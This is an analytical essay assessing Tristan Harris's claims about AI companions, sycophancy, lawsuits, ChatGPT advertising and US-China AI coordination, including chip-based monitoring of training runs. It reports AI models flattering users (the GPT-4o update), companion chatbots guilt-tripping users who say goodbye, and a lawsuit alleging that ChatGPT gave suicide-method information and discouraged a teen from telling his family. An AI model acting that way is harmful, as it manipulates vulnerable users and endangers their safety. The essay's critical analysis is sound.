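Two survey figures in Bartlett's interview come from *Hand in Hand* (2025), a report for which the Center for Democracy & Technology surveyed about 1,000 high school students. One in five students said that they or someone they know has had a romantic relationship with AI, and 42% said that they or someone they know has used it as a companion.

The words "or someone they know" can greatly increase the share of students who answer yes. Suppose each student knows the habits of 20 others, and AI romances are scattered at random. If only 1% of students had one, 19% would truthfully answer yes. The real share could be higher than 1%, but we can't tell from the survey.

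*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third said they had used AI as a companion, and 68% said they had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both.

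*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports an earlier trial that followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomised only the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice. Participants chose how much they talked, so the trial leaves the same doubt about whether heavy use caused these differences.

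Harris adds that, according to *Harvard Business Review*, personal therapy became the top use of ChatGPT. The article, by Marc Zao-Sanders (2025), put "therapy/companionship" first, but it ranked uses of generative AI in general and relied largely on posts in online forums. People are more likely to post about a chatbot's help with a personal crisis than about its help with routine work.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, an OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025), used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, so Harris's claim is wrong about what most people do with ChatGPT. But users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 340 million. The study also excluded users who gave their age as under 18, the group that worries Harris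 most.

### Sycophancy as a product feature

Harris's best evidence that chatbots can develop the same problems as social media feeds is an episode from April 2025. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, absurdly flattering, and withdrew the update within days. Harris says the company designed the model to be sycophantic. OpenAI said it had given extra weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's account supports Harris's incentive argument better than his own does, because if training rewards whatever users like, a model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it.

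*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A company guided by users' ratings or return visits will therefore tend to make its chatbot worse for them.

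Some companion apps seem to encourage attachment more directly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes to AI companions. The chatbots answered more than a third of them with guilt-tripping, neediness or a similar tactic, and in experiments such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages.

GPT-4o's later history shows that users' attachment to a model can put pressure on a company, and that the company can resist it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored access for paying customers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT anyway in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. A small number of very attached customers can delay such a decision, but may be too few to prevent it.

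### The Raine case and the other lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT began as his homework helper, became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out. Harris quotes the chatbot as asking to be "the one place" where Adam shared his plans. In the complaint, the chatbot offers to be "the first place where someone actually sees you". That wording is less explicit about shutting others out, although the family says the effect was the same.

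OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply of November 2025. It argued that Raine had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Harris told Bartlett that his team at the Center for Humane Technology were expert advisers on the case, so he knows it well but isn't neutral.

He describes seven more suits, filed that November, as cases of children who killed themselves or tried to, but only one concerns a child, a 17-year-old who died by suicide. Three others concern adults who died by suicide, and the remaining three were brought by adults who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions or a breakdown. Harris's mistake matters because, if the allegations are true, the suits suggest that the danger is not confined to teenagers.

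Harris also mentions a case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by several families. As with Meta, the settlement means no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused the harm.

Lawsuits can't show how common such cases are, and among a billion users some will be in crisis whatever a chatbot does. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. How ChatGPT answers them matters a great deal, even if it caused none of their distress.

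### Advertising arrives

Harris conceded to Bartlett that chatbots were "not currently optimized for advertising and engagement". He had heard that OpenAI was considering advertising, and said this "would be a catastrophe", because chatbots would then be designed to get attention by appealing to what users already believe.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test ads. Labeled ads appear under answers for users of the free version and of Go, the cheapest subscription. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers. During the test, it kept ads away from users it believed to be under 18 and from topics such as mental health. One of its principles is directly relevant to Harris's fear: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

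ChatGPT uses separate systems to pick ads and write answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries to find suitable ads, and a language model reads the chat and suggests candidates. Advertisers then compete in an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

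The ad business has grown quickly, reaching more than 100,000 advertisers and 83 countries by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that ad revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) warns that this pace may not last.

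So far this is not the catastrophe Harris described, because of how advertisers pay. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI says that most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase. Someone who asks which dishwasher to buy and leaves after two minutes may therefore earn OpenAI more than someone who talks about their loneliness until three in the morning. A social media feed can show more ads for every extra minute a user stays, whereas ChatGPT's rules, if OpenAI keeps to them, prevent it from earning ad money from conversations in which users are most vulnerable.

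Two concerns remain. Depending on the country and a user's settings, OpenAI may choose ads using context from beyond the current conversation. The more people tell ChatGPT about themselves, the better OpenAI can target them, which gives it a new reason to want them to confide in ChatGPT. OpenAI also might not keep its promise about time spent. In *ChatGPT ads hit 100m in six weeks*, PPC Land points out that ad-funded platforms eventually come under pressure to show more ads and keep people on them longer, and doubts whether OpenAI's commitment will survive its revenue targets.

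### Who pays for AI

Those targets are already a problem. OpenAI made an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnoEdge's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A company in that position will find it hard to turn down advertising revenue.

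But advertising is still a small part of its income. Friar's figures amount to 4% to 6% of total revenue, which is running at about $50 billion a year. TechnoEdge reports that revenue from business customers doubled in a single quarter and led the company's growth. An employer who pays for software that writes code or handles invoices wants the work done quickly and has no use for a chatbot that keeps staff talking.

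The comparison is less clear for subscriptions. Each answer uses computing power that the company pays for, so a subscriber on a flat fee who chats all night is less profitable than one who asks three questions a day. But the company wants both to renew, and attachment is a good reason to renew. Harris himself says that people who need a chatbot more will pay more, and that high user numbers help a company raise its next round of investment. The comparison with social media is therefore strongest for companion apps and the free version of ChatGPT, and weakest for AI sold to businesses.

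The comparison with social media doesn't extend to the dangers discussed in the first half of the interview. The labs are racing to build AGI, and its value doesn't depend on how long people spend talking to a chatbot. A company that gave up advertising and made its chatbot dull would still have the same reason to race. When Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that teen suicides and AI psychosis are "just the arms race dynamic", he spoke as though one incentive explained everything.

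## What does Harris propose, and could it work?

A single legislature could adopt some of Harris's proposals, such as safety testing and limits on AI companions. But safer chatbots would not affect the race to AGI. To slow it, he needs the United States and China to agree, and he spends a good part of the interview arguing that they could.

### Who would have to do what

Harris wants AI companies to give up on AGI and build narrow AI, systems designed for one limited purpose. His examples in The Singju Post's transcript include tutors that don't try to be a child's best friend, therapy programs that stick to cognitive behavioural exercises, and tools for farms and factories. He says these would raise output without replacing workers faster than they can retrain or creating something nobody can control.

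Harris wants legislatures to require safety testing to a common standard. Companies would also have to disclose what their labs are doing, especially before they reach recursive self-improvement, so that governments negotiating a treaty know what they are negotiating about. Employees could report dangers without losing their stock options. Liability laws would make companies pay for the harm they cause, and AI companions for children would have to meet safety rules. Harris told Bartlett that companies currently have no duty to test. That was broadly true in the United States, but since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general models to evaluate them for serious risks.

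Harris wants the leading powers to pause, slow down or set red lines until someone knows how to make AI controllable, and to monitor advanced chips as they monitor uranium. When Bartlett suggests that citizens protest, Harris replies, "I think it's going to come to that." He also asks viewers to vote only for politicians who treat AI as a top issue, and to send the video to the ten most powerful people they know, who would each send it to ten more.

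Harris proposes narrow AI, but it is unclear whether "narrow" describes the product or the underlying model. His example for tutoring is Khan Academy, which built its AI tutor, Khanmigo, on OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4. If "narrow" describes the product, labs can keep working towards AGI and sell limited versions of it. If it describes the model, the restriction would slow the race but also prohibit the kind of tutor he recommends.

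### From clarity to action

Harris thinks people will act once they see clearly where the race is going and know that others see it too. He says that "if everybody knows that everybody else knows, then we would choose something different". Game theorists call this common knowledge. An official who privately thinks the race is reckless may keep quiet because she assumes her colleagues accept it. If she knows they share her view, and that they know she does, she risks much less by speaking up. This is why Harris wants powerful people to pass the same video to one another.

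The mechanism is plausible, but *The Social Dilemma* is a discouraging test of it. Harris says the film made the problem clear to everyone, but admits that he and his colleagues "weren't ready" to turn its impact into concrete steps. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, he says 13 years passed between when he first talked about a tobacco-style trial for social media and when one took place. If AGI is two to ten years away, as he told Bartlett, another 13-year wait would be too long.

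Bartlett objects that clarity did not work for climate change. He says decades of warnings, such as Al Gore's 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, did not persuade countries like China to scale back production. Harris concedes that agreement gets harder the closer a technology is to the centre of the economy. He says agreement on AI is even harder than on fossil fuels because AI also brings scientific and military advantages, and calls it "the hardest coordination challenge that we will ever face".

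This is a big concession, because a lack of clarity can't explain most of governments' delay on climate change. They have understood the basic facts for decades. Harris needs to show that states will give up something valuable when they understand the danger, and he offers his historical precedents as evidence.

### Will China build it anyway?

Bartlett raises the usual objection that if America slowed down, China would reach AGI first and Americans would become its "lapdog". Harris replies that people who say this agree America should slow down because AI is uncontrollable, but then assume China would build an AI that obeys. He says China would be building the same uncontrollable AI, and that the Communist Party doesn't want that either because it cares most about survival and control.

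This exposes an inconsistency, but only in people who already agree that AI is uncontrollable. An official in Beijing or Washington may think that engineers will solve the problem, or that the danger is several generations of models away. AI could also give a state better weapons and hackers long before anyone loses control of it, so a state that held back might be at a disadvantage even if Harris is right about how the race ends.

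In October 2026, Harris said that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" is greater than each side's fear of losing to the other, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). But as in the earlier example of two labs, mistrust can keep states racing even when they share this fear, unless each can check what the other is doing.

China's public position gives Harris some support. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to address AI's risks and keep the technology under human control, while Donald Trump publicly opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Xi risked little by making this offer, since a country that is behind would gain from almost any agreement that slows the country ahead.

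Harris also suggests that China may not be racing to AGI. He cites an August 2025 *New York Times* essay by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the technology analyst Selina Xu, and says that China is concentrating on practical uses such as manufacturing and government services. Schmidt and Xu write only that China is much less concerned than Silicon Valley with surpassing human intelligence, and they warn that America could fall behind in using existing AI. They are arguing for a different way of competing, whereas Harris is arguing for restraint.

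The evidence from 2026 that China isn't putting AGI first is stronger for its government than for its companies. Asia Times reported that by mid-2026 the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. But reportedly none of the chips had arrived, because Beijing was restricting purchases, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. A government that wanted AGI above everything else would probably have taken the chips, although Beijing may just be protecting its own chip industry.

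The claim that China isn't pursuing AGI is at best half true, because some Chinese companies clearly want to build it. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has named it as his company's goal. Amodei's estimate of a short American lead also suggests that Chinese labs are building the same kind of general system, although he is arguing against a pause and so has a reason to describe the race as close.

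### How chips could verify an agreement

Harris compares advanced chips to uranium because both are scarce ingredients of something dangerous. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Inspectors could therefore count chips as they leave the factory and keep a register of who owns them.

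A register doesn't show what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would then read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, rerun short stretches of the training and check the results against the record. If a developer passed off a banned run as a permitted one, the fingerprints wouldn't match.

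Inspectors could check a sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and a banned run uses 10,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of missing the run altogether.

Harris also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement true without revealing anything else. A lab could use one to prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size while keeping its code and data secret. But producing such a proof takes far more computing power than the original calculation, which is a serious obstacle for large training runs.

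The sampling calculation fails for chips that aren't on the register, including those sold before it existed. The more China relies on its own chips, the less anyone can learn by watching Nvidia's sales, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well. The comparison with uranium is imperfect because weapons-grade uranium is physically different from reactor fuel, whereas the same chip can train a banned model or forecast the weather. As researchers find ways to train good models with less computing power, the limit would have to keep falling. Harris admits monitoring is hard and says people are working on it. He is right that monitoring could make an agreement much easier to trust, but two governments would first have to accept very intrusive inspections.

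### Do the precedents hold?

Harris cites several cases in which rivals cooperated against a shared danger. We can learn more from them about AI if we ask what made cooperation possible in each.

| Precedent | Was there a substitute? | Could others see cheating? | What did states give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, other chemicals | Largely, from air samples | A profitable but replaceable product |
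| US–Soviet arms control | No | Mostly, by satellite and later inspection | Some weapons, but not their deterrent |
| Blinding-laser ban, 1995 | Yes, other weapons | Poorly, as there are no inspections | Very little |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | None needed | No | Very little |
| Indus Waters Treaty, 1960 | Partly, new canals and dams | Yes, from river flows | Claims to shared rivers |

The Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, the chemicals in aerosols and refrigerators that were destroying the ozone layer. Harris credits scientific clarity, and it did matter. But DuPont, the largest producer, was also developing replacements it could sell, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

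Monitoring worked too. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. An AI treaty could copy the payments and trade restrictions but not this monitoring, because air samples can't reveal a secret training run.

Harris gets the order of events in nuclear arms control wrong. He says *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, helped lead to the first arms control talks between Reagan and Gorbachev. ABC broadcast the film in 1983, 15 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature and 11 years after the first US–Soviet limits on strategic weapons. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed", but in the same entry he concluded that America must do all it could to have a deterrent. Seeing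 the danger clearly can lead people to arm as well as to negotiate. The public had also already seen Hiroshima, and AI has had no comparable disaster.

The 1995 ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep the lasers they use for aiming and measuring distance. Harris thinks the ban prevented an arms race over blinding weapons, but countries had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy.

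He also says Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in a declaration that was not a formal agreement. That wording leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning systems, for example. Neither leader was likely to want a machine to make the final decision anyway.

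The Indus Waters Treaty divided six rivers between India and Pakistan. Harris says the two countries collaborated during a shooting war. They signed the treaty in peacetime, in 1960, but it survived the wars of 1965 and 1971. He doesn't mention that India suspended it in April 2025, seven months before the interview, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in an attack unrelated to water. Even a treaty whose terms are easy to check can fail when relations between the countries that signed it collapse.

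The 1972 convention against biological weapons, which Harris leaves out, may be a closer precedent for AI. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a civilian one. None of Harris's examples shows rivals giving up a technology that was central to their economies, had no good substitute and was easy to hide. They do show that enemies can agree on limited measures, which makes a ban on a few specific dangers more realistic than a general halt.

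### The Roadmap and the Human Movement

In spring 2026 Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, made more specific proposals in *The AI Roadmap*. It sets out seven principles, covering subjects including safety testing, work and the concentration of power. The Center presented it alongside *The AI Doc*, a documentary featuring Harris that opened in March. There is no evidence that the Bartlett interview led to the Roadmap or to any of the government action later in the year.

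The Roadmap's most developed idea is that the law should treat AI as a product, so that its makers owe users the same duty of care as a car manufacturer. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would write this into federal law. When the podcast's host asked what should change first, Pete Furlong, a policy analyst at the Center, chose clear accountability. This is a sensible place to start because it changes companies' incentive to cut corners and doesn't require China's consent. The sixth principle calls for internationally agreed limits, but the Center's summary doesn't specify any limits or a way to check compliance.

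The Center also launched the Human Movement, which Harris and Raskin say includes diplomats who bring countries together, employees who threaten to resign, and people who put down their phones on a plane to smile at a baby. Such a broad definition makes the movement easy to join but makes its success hard to judge. Their most concrete request was that Americans question candidates about AI before the midterm elections.

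Many voters agree with Harris when polled. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which Harris endorsed, reports a poll in which 69% of US voters supported prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. Only 9% disagreed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, ran the poll. The results don't show that anyone would change their vote, however. Humans in Control (2026), a separate campaign to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 election, considers lack of political will the main obstacle but says public pressure alone won't be enough.

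Some critics doubt that the pressure comes from the public. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier, a hostile partisan newsletter, describes Humans First, an ally of the Center, as a front for groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. It says most accounts on Humans First's early Instagram page belonged to staff of such organisations. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence about the Center's own supporters, and many movements began with professional organisers.

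### What governments did in 2026

In June, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. That system comes close to the testing Harris wanted, but without the transparency. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell what the government tests for or why it might block a model.

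The US and China have talked about AI more than Harris's critics might have expected. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

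Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Like the Biden–Xi statement, the agreement requires little of either side, and nobody can verify it. A working channel could matter more, because governments that report accidents to each other may gradually come to agree on how dangerous AI is.

Britain has proposed something closer to what Harris wants. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said humans must always keep control of AI and Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement. The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

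Britain's AI Security Institute gave a reason for urgency when it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks drag on, Britain could end up with neither the agreement nor the law. The United States, a G20 member, has just rejected global rules.

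### The case against the programme

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for AI legislation "regulatory capture", Axios reported. He meant that a leading company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Like Harris's plan, Amodei's includes mandatory outside testing, which a large lab can afford much more easily than a start-up can. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the largest training runs. The charge fits Harris less well, because he doesn't run an AI company and the liability he wants would cost the biggest ones most. But a treaty that froze AI at its present level could protect whoever was ahead when it took effect.

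Enforcement could also concentrate power in governments. Harris warns of two bad futures, one in which everybody has dangerous AI and another in which a few companies or states control it and use it for surveillance. Monitoring the world's chips makes the first less likely but gives governments more of the control he fears in the second. He asks for a "narrow path" with checks and balances, and proposes new rights to protect people from AI-assisted manipulation. He doesn't say who would check the body that approves training runs.

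A pause would also delay benefits that Harris accepts are real, including cures for cancer. He argues that narrow AI can deliver much of the good without the danger. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a strong example from biology, and it won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But general models have since made discoveries too, and limiting them would mean fewer such discoveries. How much benefit a pause would sacrifice depends on how far specialised systems can replace general ones, and Harris offers no estimate.
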